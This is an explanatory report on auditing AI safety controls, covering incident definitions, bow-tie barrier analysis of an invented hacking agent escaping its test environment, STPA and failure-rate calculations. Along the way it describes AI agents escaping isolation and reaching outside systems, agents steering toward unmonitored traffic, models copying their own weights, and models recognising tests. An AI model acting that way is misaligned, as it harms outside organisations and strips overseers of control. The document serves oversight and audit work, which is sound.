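# Auditing AI safety controls against incident data

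## What an audit of AI safety controls has to show

AI safety controls are measures developers use to try to keep their AI systems from causing harm, or to limit the harm when prevention fails. Some controls are part of the model, the trained program that writes text or takes actions. Others are ordinary computer security or people with the authority to step in. Developers usually call these measures safeguards and describe them in safety policies and in the reports they publish with new models. An audit checks those descriptions against evidence.

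A control that a company has documented may not work in practice. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but in 2017 intruders broke in through known software vulnerabilities that it had left unpatched. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites the breach as a case where oversight was formally sound but technical controls failed. An auditor who checked only the paperwork could have given Equifax a clean report, and an auditor of an AI company could make the same mistake. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, treats it as an open problem how auditors and users can judge safeguards that a company has implemented, or has only reported as implemented.

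### Design, implementation and effectiveness

An audit has to show whether a control would stop the harm if it worked perfectly. This depends on the control's design, and some controls would not. Suppose a company fears that a thief will copy its model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests would not stop the thief, and neither would filtering its output. Gomez and colleagues point out that model-level controls offer no protection against theft of the weights. An auditor can often settle this question from descriptions of the control and the threat.

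An audit has to show that a declared control is implemented, meaning that it exists, is running, and covers what the company says it covers. Coverage is easy to overstate, and a monitor cannot catch a dangerous action in traffic it doesn't receive. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that only about 75 to 94% of the internal traffic from OpenAI's more powerful agents was eligible for monitoring. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that the estimate describes the system on and before 21 July 2026, and that OpenAI was already expanding it.

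A control is effective if, once in place, it works when needed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. This figure probably combines cases where a monitor was running but raised no alert with cases where there was no monitor, so it mixes failures of effectiveness with failures of implementation.

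An audit should separate a monitor's coverage from its catch rate, because the share of dangerous actions it catches overall depends on both. Suppose a monitor covers 80% of agent traffic and catches 90% of the dangerous actions in that traffic. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across all traffic, it catches 72% of them overall (0.8 × 0.9). The overall figure could be much lower if an agent or an attacker can steer towards the uncovered 20%. In either case, a company that quotes the 90% overstates how much its monitor catches overall.

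Professional auditors usually assess "design effectiveness" and "operational effectiveness", as Gomez and colleagues explain. Operational effectiveness covers both whether a control is running and whether it succeeds. For AI, there is a practical reason to separate these two questions, because they need different evidence. Configuration records and traffic counts can show that a classifier is running, but an auditor needs tests or real incidents to show that it recognises a dangerous request. At least one developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already makes part of this separation in its own reporting. Its report on the "ASL-3 Deployment Standard", a set of protections that its safety policy requires, sets out the safeguards plan in one chapter and analyses the safeguards' effectiveness in another.

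### The controls of an AI developer

The names vary from company to company, but most of the controls fall under eight headings.

| Control | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | On demand, when such a request arrives |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate programs screen what goes into the model and what comes out, and block harmful material | Screening is continuous; blocking happens on demand |
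| Isolated test environments | Keep a model under test away from the internet and from real systems | Continuously |
| Access limits | Restrict who can use a model, and which files, tools and networks an agent can reach | Continuously |
| Monitoring of agents | Tracks what agents do and raises alerts | Continuously, with further checks of stored logs at intervals |
| Human review of alerts | A person decides whether an alert is genuine and what to do about it | On demand |
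| Shutdown | Stops an agent, a model or a whole service | On demand |
| Incident response | Contains the damage, finds the cause and informs the people affected | On demand |

The right-hand column affects what an auditor should count. A gap in an isolated environment is dangerous for as long as it stays open, so the natural measure is the number of hours per year that a gap was open. A broken shutdown procedure does no damage until someone needs it, and the fault can go unnoticed for months, so the natural measure is the share of shutdown attempts that fail. Classifiers run on every request, but most requests are harmless, so their failure rate on harmless requests (blocking a chemistry student, for example) should be measured separately from their failure rate on dangerous ones.

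On-demand controls also depend on the controls before them. An engineer is unlikely to shut down an agent that has raised no alert, and an alert is of little use if nobody reads it. Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers use fast filters to screen traffic as it passes, slower and more thorough classifiers to examine whatever the filters flag, and other monitors to review accumulated logs periodically. A person then has to sort genuine alerts from false ones, which is a burden when there are many. A monitor can therefore work correctly while the control as a whole fails because there are too few reviewers.

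Anthropic's safeguards plan also includes a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who report weaknesses) and threat intelligence. These help the company find faults in its blocking controls but don't block anything themselves.

### Hazards, demands, near misses and incidents

Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills in an isolated environment. The agent's ability to break into computers is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. If the agent tries to reach the open internet, the attempt is a demand on the isolation, meaning an occasion on which a control has to act. If the isolation holds, nothing further happens, and quite possibly nobody records the attempt.

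If the agent gets out, there has been a control failure, which means that a control was missing, was not running, or ran but did not succeed. If a monitor then raises an alert and an engineer stops the agent before it touches anybody else's computers, the event is a near miss, or precursor, in which some controls failed but the remaining ones, or luck, prevented serious harm. If the engineer is too late, the agent enters another company's systems. OpenAI's agents did this in the summer of 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts.

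*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counts as incidents both events that caused harm and events that could have caused harm but did not. This broad definition is the useful one for an auditor, because the isolation in the example failed in the same way whether or not the engineer acted in time. It also means that incidents and control failures are different units. One incident may include several control failures as well as successes, such as the monitor in the example, while a harm for which the developer had no control at all points to a gap in design.

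### Why counts of AI incidents disagree

Wei and Heim note that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus definition of an AI incident. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that regulations and databases differ on whether near misses count as incidents and whether there must be actual harm.

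The near miss above, in which the agent escaped and went no further, counts as an incident under only some of the definitions that Sidhu and colleagues collect. It qualifies for the AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI. The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, would include it only if it became public. The OECD would not count it as an incident, because nobody suffered harm, but the OECD's own news-based monitor could list it as a "hazard", which *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes as an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". (Wei and Heim use "hazard" for a condition of the system.) The escape is not a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act either. California's law, SB 53, covers some events before harm occurs, but only if the model deceived its developer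 in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition.

So the same event can be an incident, a hazard or neither, depending on who is counting, and totals vary as a result. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled the three databases, screened the OECD's news reports for actual harm, merged duplicates and counted 9,001 incidents. Of these, 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together, and 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor. Without the OECD source, the total would have been less than a third as large.

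Some database entries are doubtful under any definition of an AI incident. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) points to an AIAAIC entry about industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre, which is not really the outcome of an AI application. Sidhu and colleagues list as unresolved whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, and a flaw in one model can recur across many deployments. The same problem now arises outside databases. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation, and it is hard to tell whether 80 is a large number without knowing what counts as one loss of control.

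### Audits, evaluations and policy reviews

Much of what companies call safety testing is evaluation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use that word for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. Verification, in their terms, confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit can draw on both. In it a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, in order to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. (Brundage and colleagues grade that assurance in four levels, by how much the auditor has to take on trust.)

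A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for instance how many hacking tasks it completes. The score helps establish the size of the hazard but doesn't show whether the model's isolation holds or whether anybody reads the alerts. Before the autumn of 2026, when companies began placing assessors inside their offices, they brought in outside researchers to assess capabilities and look for loopholes in safety measures, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The search for loopholes is relevant to controls, and some other evaluations directly test a company's safety protocols. An auditor should use these evaluations. They become part of an audit once somebody asks which control the result concerns, whether that control is the one now running, and what the company claimed about it.

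In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, researchers say that evaluations often cannot accurately predict how a system will behave in the real world, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports a similar argument from Anthropic about refusal rates: a model may decline a single request but comply later in a conversation, after the user has gradually changed the context. A refusal rate from single prompts, even if accurate, would therefore not show how well the control works in ordinary use.

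An audit can cover the systems around a model as well as the model itself. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) distinguishes functional audits, which continue benchmark testing after release, from operational audits, which cover logging, data pipelines and the reliability of the service. Neither kind can replace the other. Gomez and colleagues observe that an audit of the surrounding systems can establish whether a company would detect and contain a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training), but not how often jailbreaks succeed, which requires testing the model.

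Reviewing a company's published policies costs less than any other kind of audit. It can answer some questions about how controls are designed and establish what the company has promised. But public documents rarely give the exact conditions of an evaluation, and readers cannot tell from them whether the company softened or withheld bad results, as Brundage and colleagues complain. Even a candid policy document cannot show that a monitor is currently running.

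### Incident data as evidence

Incidents have a great advantage over tests because no tester designed them. They show how a control responded to a real demand, with the staff who happened to be on duty, the settings somebody had forgotten to change and the other controls that were supposed to help. An incident can also place demands on several controls at once, whereas a test usually isolates one. Developers have begun to reuse incident data in their tests. Kumari reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described testing its monitoring systems against both recorded and simulated incidents.

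Incident data records a control's failures but mostly omits its successes. To work out how often the control fails, an audit also needs the number of demands, meaning the number of times the control was needed. Suppose two companies have each logged ten escapes from isolated environments, but agents tried to get out 100 times at the first and 100,000 times at the second. Their incident lists look identical, although the isolation fails one time in ten at the first company and one time in ten thousand at the second.

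Nuclear regulation offers a partial remedy. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reporting criteria include events that led to the manual or automatic activation of certain plant systems. Such a rule records successful interventions as well as failures. An AI developer could similarly log every attempt that its isolation blocked, though undetected attempts would still be missing.

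Incident counts also depend on how well companies detect incidents. A company that improves its monitoring will find more incidents, at least at first, even if its agents behave as before, and a company that monitors badly will look safe. Outsiders can't rely on companies to fill the gaps. In the securities filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents they were involved in. Filings are written for investors, so this is a narrow measure of how open companies are. But most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from other sources, often journalists, who are far more likely to hear about a harm than a near miss. International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

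## Mapping hazards and controls with bow-tie and barrier analysis

One incident can involve several controls, so an auditor needs to know what each control was supposed to stop. A bow-tie diagram shows this. The top event, the moment when people lose control over a hazard, is in the middle, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. The controls, which analysts call barriers in this setting, sit on the lines that connect the causes and consequences to the top event. Preventive barriers on the left are meant to stop a cause from leading to the top event, and mitigating barriers on the right are meant to limit the harm afterwards.

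*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the bow-tie as a fault tree joined to an event tree. A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event through its causes, joining them with AND (all must happen) or OR (any one is enough). An event tree works forwards from an event and branches at each safety measure according to whether the measure succeeds or fails.

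### From hazard to consequences

Suppose the invented developer that tests an agent's hacking skills in an isolated environment has built mock targets for the agent to attack. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) publishes rules for drawing bow-ties, and they apply quite well here.

DASA's *Bow Tie Methodology* defines a hazard as an ordinary activity that could cause harm, described while it is still under control. "AI risk" would be too vague to be useful, so the description should specify the setting and scale: "An agent with hacking skills attempts break-in tasks in an isolated environment, with up to 100 copies running at once."

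The top event in the illustration is "an AI agent under test acts on a system outside its test environment". It happens when an outside system receives any request that the test does not permit the agent to make, so a request blocked by the isolation does not count.

A common mistake is to put the harm itself in the middle. DASA's example of a proper top event is an engine failure, which is unsafe but not yet an accident. If the developer chose "the agent damages another company's systems" as the top event, the measures for stopping an escaped agent would move to the left side, among the measures for keeping it in. An escape that did no damage would not count as a top event, so the diagram would have no clear place for near misses. A top event such as "the agent misbehaves" is too vague, because it covers many different ways of losing control, each with its own causes. DASA advises drawing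 a separate bow-tie for each top event, even when they share a hazard.

Each cause must lead to the top event directly and without help from another cause. DASA also rules out control failures as causes. "Somebody misconfigured the firewall" looks like a natural entry, but an open firewall doesn't attack anyone. A quick check is to imagine that there are no barriers and ask whether the cause would still bring about the top event. Three causes pass in the illustration:

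- The agent looks outside its environment for information or tools that would help with its task.
- The task names a real organisation's system as a target by mistake.
- The agent has a permitted connection to the outside, for downloading software, and uses it for something else.

A cause can exist long before the top event. The wrong address might sit in a task file for months before anyone runs the task.

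DASA recommends describing each consequence by naming the damage and then its cause. The illustration has three consequences: damage to another organisation's systems due to the agent's commands, exposure of private data due to the agent copying files, and continuing harm due to programs that the agent left running elsewhere. The last should have its own line because stopping the agent does not end it.

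### What counts as a barrier

Lists of safeguards tend to include things that could not stop anything, such as a policy document or a training course. DASA requires a control to be effective, independent and auditable. To be effective, a control must be aimed at the right thing and work when needed, so in practice an item has to pass four tests.

A barrier has to act on a particular cause or consequence. A strong safety culture may make every barrier on the diagram work better, but it is not itself a barrier because it does not block a particular route to the top event.

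A barrier has to be independent of whatever it guards against. DASA gives the example of a system that runs on engine power, which cannot protect against engine failure. An instruction telling the agent to stay inside its environment has the same weakness when the cause is an agent looking for a way out, because the instruction relies on the agent to follow it. The instruction might still help with the mistaken target, if the agent notices that the target is real and declines. Barriers can also share weaknesses with one another, which matters when calculating their combined reliability.

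A barrier has to be dependable, so a reviewer who reads alerts only on weekday mornings does not count as a barrier against an escape on a Saturday. It also has to be auditable, because if a monitor keeps no record of its alerts, nobody can find out how often it missed something.

Passive barriers, such as a wall or the absence of a network cable, work without having to act. An active barrier has to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. DASA rejects "fire detection system" as an entry because detecting a fire does not put it out, but accepts "Automatic operation of fire detection and suppression system", which covers all three steps.

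In an audit, monitoring, human review of alerts and shutdown count as one barrier against an escaped agent, because stopping it takes all three. The monitor detects the escape, the reviewer decides how to respond, and the shutdown stops the agent. Developers usually list these controls separately, so a reader might mistake them for three layers of protection.

### The illustrative bow-tie in full

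The invented developer has eight barriers. The first four in the table are preventive and the last four are mitigating. An escalation factor, which DASA calls a defeating factor, is a condition that weakens or disables a barrier but could not cause the top event by itself.

| Barrier | Cause or consequence it addresses | What it does | Escalation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Agent looks outside; mistaken target | Blocks traffic to every system that is not part of the test | Staff open a temporary exception and forget to close it |
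| Target check | Mistaken target | Compares each address in a task with a list of test systems, and refuses to start the run if one is not on it | The list goes out of date |
| Local copies | Misuse of a permitted connection | Provide software inside the environment, so that most tests need no outside connection | A test needs software that nobody has copied |
| Gateway filter | Misuse of a permitted connection | Lets approved downloads through and drops all other requests | Teams widen the approved list to save time |
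| Alert and stop | All three consequences | A monitor flags an outside request, an engineer judges it and halts the run | False alerts swamp the engineer, or nobody is on duty |
| Automatic cut-off | Damage; exposure of data | Ends any run that exceeds a limit on time or outgoing data | Staff raise the limits for long tests |
| No outside credentials | Damage; exposure of data | The agent holds no password or key that works elsewhere | Somebody leaves a real key in the environment |
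| Clean-up | Continuing harm | A response team tells the affected organisation what happened and helps it remove what the agent left behind | The team does not hear of the event |

Escalation factors can have controls of their own. For example, the developer could make every exception to the isolation expire after a day. DASA advises against also listing factors that might defeat those controls, because the diagram would soon become unreadable.

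Read as a fault tree, the left side contains three routes to the top event:

- The agent looks outside AND the isolation fails.
- The task names a real target AND the target check fails AND the isolation fails.
- The local copies are insufficient, so the test needs an outside connection, AND the agent misuses it AND the gateway filter fails.

Fault-tree analysts call these smallest sufficient combinations minimal cut sets, and Touzet and colleagues suggest using them to decide which weaknesses to examine first. The shortest one here is the most worrying, because the isolation is the only barrier between an agent that looks for a way out and the outside world.

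The right side of the bow-tie is simpler than an event tree. It doesn't show the 16 combinations of four barriers that can each work or fail, so it leaves out some dependencies. The clean-up can begin only if somebody knows the agent got out, and the developer would normally learn this from the same monitor that starts the alert and stop. If the monitor misses the escape, both barriers are likely to fail. The automatic cut-off would still work, because it ends a run at its limit whether or not anyone has noticed a problem.

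### Critical controls and their performance standards

An auditor rarely has time to test every barrier equally thoroughly. Mining companies have the same problem, so they select a few critical controls, whose absence or failure would greatly raise the risk of the worst outcome. The International Council on Mining and Metals' *Health and Safety Critical Control Management Good Practice Guide* (2015) sets out nine steps. A company plans the work, identifies the unwanted events that matter most, lists the controls for them and selects the critical ones. It then defines how each critical control must perform, makes someone accountable for it, adapts the scheme to each site, verifies performance, and responds when a control falls short.

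Aviation regulators select critical controls in a similar way. *Evaluating controls using function, type and criticality*, from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), suggests asking whether the operation would still be acceptable without the control, whether the control's absence would probably lead to a significant regulatory finding, and whether an equipment failure would make the operation unsafe or halt it. No single question determines whether a control is critical. The CAA also cautions that several ordinary controls failing together can be as serious as one critical control failing.

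Judged by these questions, the network isolation is critical because no sensible developer would run a hacking test without it. The alert-and-stop control is also critical because it affects all three consequences and its alert triggers the clean-up. The target check is less important because the isolation backs it up. The gateway filter is harder to classify because most tests don't need an outside connection, but in those that do, it is the only barrier against misuse of that connection. The developer could reasonably treat the filter as critical for those tests alone.

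A critical control needs a performance standard, which is a written, checkable statement of what the control must do, how fast and how reliably. DASA's risk software lets assessors score a control's effectiveness from 0 to 100, but a score of 80 is hard to interpret without such a standard. The standards below are for two barriers in the illustration and use invented figures.

| | Network isolation | Alert and stop |
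|---|---|---|
| What it must do | Block every request to a system that is not on the approved list | Detect any request that reaches an outside system, judge it and halt every copy of the agent |
| How fast | Staff close any unapproved opening within 15 minutes | Within 10 minutes of the first outside request: 2 for the alert, 5 for the decision, 3 for the halt |
| How reliably | Open for no more than 1 hour in 1,000 hours of testing | At least 95 successes in every 100 drills |
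| How staff check it | Every 5 minutes, a probe inside the environment tries to reach a harmless outside address | Unannounced drills, by day and by night, run from a simulated escape to a complete halt |
| Who is accountable | Head of infrastructure | Head of incident response |
| What follows a shortfall | All runs pause until the probe finds no opening | No new hacking test starts until the barrier passes a fresh series of drills |

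Four 15-minute openings would use up the isolation's allowance for 1,000 hours. The alert and stop works on demand, and the standard limits its probability of failure on demand (the chance that it fails when needed) to 5%.

The time limits apply to the whole barrier. A monitor that raises its alert in ten seconds doesn't help much if the engineer then takes half an hour to respond. The total time allowed should also depend on how quickly the agent could do harm. If the agent can copy a sensitive database in two minutes, a barrier that reliably stops it in ten minutes will fail to protect the data, even if it meets its standard.

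ICMM defines "verification" as checking how far a critical control meets its requirements in practice (quoted in Wolters Kluwer, 2022, a guest article on mining safety). Human actions are harder to verify than equipment. An earlier article in the same series (Wolters Kluwer, 2020) breaks a human act into four yes-or-no statements and pairs them with data sources and a collection frequency. For the engineer in the illustration, the statements might be that someone was on duty, that the alert reached that person, that they made a decision within five minutes, and that the decision was right. An auditor can check the first three against duty rosters and alert logs, but the last usually requires a drill or a later investigation.

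Mining companies have found this difficult. *ICMM updates critical control management guide to strengthen mining safety* (Nkomfe, 2026) reports that ICMM merged its guide with the *Critical Control Management Implementation Guide* (2015) in a new edition in April 2026. According to *Cross-Cutting Themes*, a mining paper, the revision aims to clarify how companies decide what counts as a control and what information a performance specification needs. If these questions were still unclear after ten years of work with mostly physical controls, AI developers should expect to disagree about them too.

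### Coding the barriers after an event

A bow-tie drawn before an incident also serves as a checklist after it. In barrier analysis, an investigator goes through the barriers that should have acted and gives each of them one of four codes:

- Absent: the barrier did not exist, or was not running at all.
- Present but degraded: it was running, but below its performance standard, before the demand came.
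- Defeated: it was up to standard, but the event got past it anyway.
- Successful: it did its job.

Industrial accidents illustrate the three failures. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes the disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where economic pressure had left the refrigeration off and poor maintenance had undermined other protections. The refrigeration would count as absent and the poorly maintained protections as degraded. At the Texas City oil refinery, which suffered an explosion, a drum meant to receive released liquid was present but too small to hold the release, so "defeated" seems the best code. Leveson does not use these codes.

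Suppose an agent in the illustration looks for a tool outside its environment and gets through an exception that somebody forgot to close. The isolation barrier is then degraded. The monitor raises an alert in time, but the engineer on duty mistakes it for a false alarm, so the alert-and-stop barrier is defeated. The automatic cut-off is absent because staff disabled it for this long test. The agent then tries to enter another company's server but fails because it has no working credentials there. That last barrier is successful, so the event is a near miss.

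The investigator doesn't code the target check, because the task contained no mistaken target and so the event didn't test the check. Coding it as successful in such cases would give the check a record of successes even if it had never been tested.

The remedy depends on whether a barrier is coded as absent, degraded or defeated. An absent barrier is a failure of implementation, and a degraded one usually is too, since its coverage or upkeep has slipped. More discipline might fix either. A defeated barrier was running as intended, so the developer has to improve its design or raise its standard. Telling degraded from defeated requires a performance standard set before the event. Without one, an investigator can only guess whether the barrier was good enough, and hindsight will probably influence the guess.

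### Bow-ties for AI so far

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviewed ten techniques from other industries for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It recommended bow-ties because they are simple, quick and focused on controls. It also noted two drawbacks: a bow-tie may only record what people already know, and a detailed one would be useful to an attacker, so companies would have to protect it. An auditor who wants to publish a company's bow-tie would face the same security problem.

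One of the paper's examples is a model copying itself during or just after training. The diagram shows physical access controls on both sides, as prevention and as mitigation. This is reasonable if there are two separate sets of controls. If there is only one, the failure that let the model copy itself may also have disabled the barrier meant to limit the damage.

Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie around the top event "human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent". Its preventive barriers are red teaming (having testers attack the system to find weaknesses), limits on computing power, and tools for interpreting a model's internal workings. Only the limits on computing power look like a complete barrier by DASA's standard, because red teaming and interpretability tools can detect a problem but somebody still has to decide and act. The top event is also very broad, and an auditor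 would need a narrower one that an investigator could find at a specific moment in a log. This is a small fault in the sketch, which is one entry in a table comparing techniques.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) offers a large catalogue that analysts can use to fill in a bow-tie diagram. It labels measures still at the research stage as experimental, which is useful to know before listing one as a barrier. But it counts a measure's inadequacy as a possible source of risk, whereas DASA does not accept a control failure as a cause. An analyst would have to sort the catalogue's risk sources into causes and escalation factors before using them.

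In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for about an hour each. All of them built AI agents for users and had some experience of dealing with the risks of those agents. Each developer filled in a bow-tie for one risk their team had tried to reduce, listing its causes, its consequences and the controls for both.

The most common controls restricted what the agent could do or checked its work. Fifteen developers limited their agents to predetermined actions, responses or formats, 14 validated the agent's actions, and 11 filtered the data going in or out. Seven required a person to approve or revise what the agent did. Thirteen said that mature controls did not yet exist, and 17 worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls also ran on language models. One developer described such a control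 as "another point of failure". Another used a disclaimer as a mitigation and called it "a crappy solution". A disclaimer would also fail the tests for a barrier, because it cannot detect or stop anything.

A checking agent may not be independent of the agent it checks. If both run on the same model, an input that misleads one may well mislead the other. Lee and colleagues interviewed developers but did not test the controls, so their study cannot show how often this happens. The sample came from one company and leaned towards people who already thought about risk, so the 13 who lacked mature controls may understate the problem elsewhere. The study also did not compare bow-ties with another method, so it cannot show whether drawing one led developers to notice anything new.

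### Interactions between working controls

Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that bow-ties assume a linear chain of causes and ignore interactions between the items on the diagram. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers this a serious flaw. She argues that most traditional tools, including the bow-tie, treat accidents as chains of failures, but many modern accidents happen while every component works as designed. Software in particular does not wear out, but it can cause accidents by doing what its developers told it to do in circumstances where that is unsafe.

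In the illustration, suppose the automatic cut-off ends a run and then clears the environment for the next test, as designed. This deletes the record of what the agent did outside the environment, which the clean-up team needs. The cut-off has met its standard and the team is ready and competent, but the programs the agent left on somebody else's server keep running because nobody knows where they are. The diagram puts the two barriers on separate lines and does not show that one could disable the other.

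Leveson's point also applies to management. At Texas City, company audits identified serious risks but no one intervened, and staff reports of problems were unwelcome. An analyst could add "managers ignore warnings" to a bow-tie as an escalation factor, but it would apply to nearly every barrier, and the diagram would not explain why managers ignore them.

Her alternative is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as keeping a system within safe limits. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, goes through its four stages for an AI company. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the system states that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each process, the commands passed down and the feedback returned. Next they ask how each command could be unsafe, and finally they work out how such a command could come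 about.

In the illustration, one command is the engineer's order to stop a run. Analysts using STPA ask whether harm could follow if the engineer gives no order, if the order itself causes a problem, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts for the wrong length of time. For example, the stop might end too soon because staff restart the agent before they have found the opening it used. To explain an order that comes too late, the analysts would look at what the engineer believed was happening. Perhaps the dashboard updates every 20 minutes and still shows the agent as idle, so the order is late even though the dashboard and the engineer are both working normally. When the analysts ask the same questions about the cut-off's command to end a run, they have a good chance of discovering the deleted records.

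Koessler and Schuett call STPA time-consuming to learn and apply, and note that there is no standard way to use it. Mylius replies that a company can start small. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This estimate is encouraging but retrospective, and the pilot concerned a service's reliability, which is narrower than the safety of an AI agent. Mylius's own demonstration analyses a deployment described in another paper and follows only one of 18 hazards through to the end, so it gives little indication of how much work a full analysis would take at a working company.

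STPA's inventors claim that it identifies more causes than other techniques, but Koessler and Schuett report that this is contested and that STPA may find different causes rather than additional ones. It also produces no failure rates, which is a drawback for an audit, although Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the better guide where data are sparse.

*Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) proposes extending the bow-tie beyond its linear form, while accepting that the simple version has stayed popular for some forty years because it prompts useful discussion. Koessler and Schuett suggest an easier compromise, in which the analyst starts with a bow-tie and uses STPA on the complicated parts. This suits an auditor, who needs a definite list of barriers to inspect and test. The auditor can then add the STPA findings to the bow-tie, where the deleted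 records become an escalation factor on the clean-up. The developer can address this by copying the logs elsewhere before the cut-off clears the environment.

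## Calculating how reliable a control is

A bow-tie diagram shows which barriers must fail before harm follows, but an auditor also needs to know how often each one fails. For a control that acts on demand, the usual measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the control fails when it is needed. If a shutdown procedure fails in 3 emergencies out of 100, its PFD is 0.03. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the PFD. A control with a PFD of 0.01 has a factor of 100, meaning it makes the harmful event 100 times rarer.

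### The bands of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety systems that rely on electronics and software. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and itemis, a software company, lists their numerical bands in its glossary.

| Level | Average PFD, for rare demands | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
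| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

"Rare" here means no more than one demand a year. Most AI controls face demands far more often, since a popular model may receive dangerous requests every minute. The PFD can still be measured for them as the share of demands on which the control fails, but the SIL labels don't apply.

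The two performance standards from the illustrative bow-tie show how strict the SIL bands are. The standard for the alert-and-stop barrier allows it to fail in 5% of drills, which would fall within SIL 1. The network isolation works continuously, and its standard allows four 15-minute openings in 1,000 hours, or 0.004 failures per hour. That rate is 400 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

A control also needs more than a low measured failure rate to earn a SIL. As itemis explains, the numbers apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out part, whereas nobody can assign a meaningful probability to faults in software or a specification. The standard therefore adds requirements for how engineers develop the system. AI controls mostly fail through software and specification faults, so a developer whose classifier misses 0.5% of dangerous requests in tests can report that figure but shouldn't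 call the classifier SIL 2.

### Multiplying the layers

Chemical engineers combine PFDs in layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, gives the formula for a single cause:

event rate = rate of demands × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent of one another and of whatever caused the demand. In the illustration, the top event is an agent acting on a system outside its test environment, and the preventive side of the bow-tie has three routes to it. All figures below are invented.

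| Cause | Demands per year | PFDs of the barriers | Escapes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent looks outside | 200 | Isolation 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Mistaken target | 10 | Target check 0.05 × isolation 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Misuse of a permitted connection | 40 | Local copies 0.1 × gateway filter 0.02 | 0.08 |

The isolation's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the share of time it may be open, which is correct if agents try to get through it at random times. The figure for local copies means that one test in ten needs software that nobody has copied. The 40 demands are the misuses that would occur if every test had an outside connection.

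The total is about 0.28 escapes a year, or one every three and a half years. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total. About 71% of the expected escapes come from agents that look outside, so halving the time the isolation is open would prevent about a third of all escapes. Less than 1% come from mistaken targets, so a better target check would prevent almost none.

The calculation can continue on the other side of the bow-tie. Suppose the barriers against damage to another organisation's systems are the alert and stop (0.05), the automatic cut-off (0.2) and the lack of outside credentials (0.1). Multiplying these by 0.28 gives 0.00028 damaging events a year, or one in about 3,600 years. No AI developer has a record nearly long enough to check this figure, and the true rate is probably much higher.

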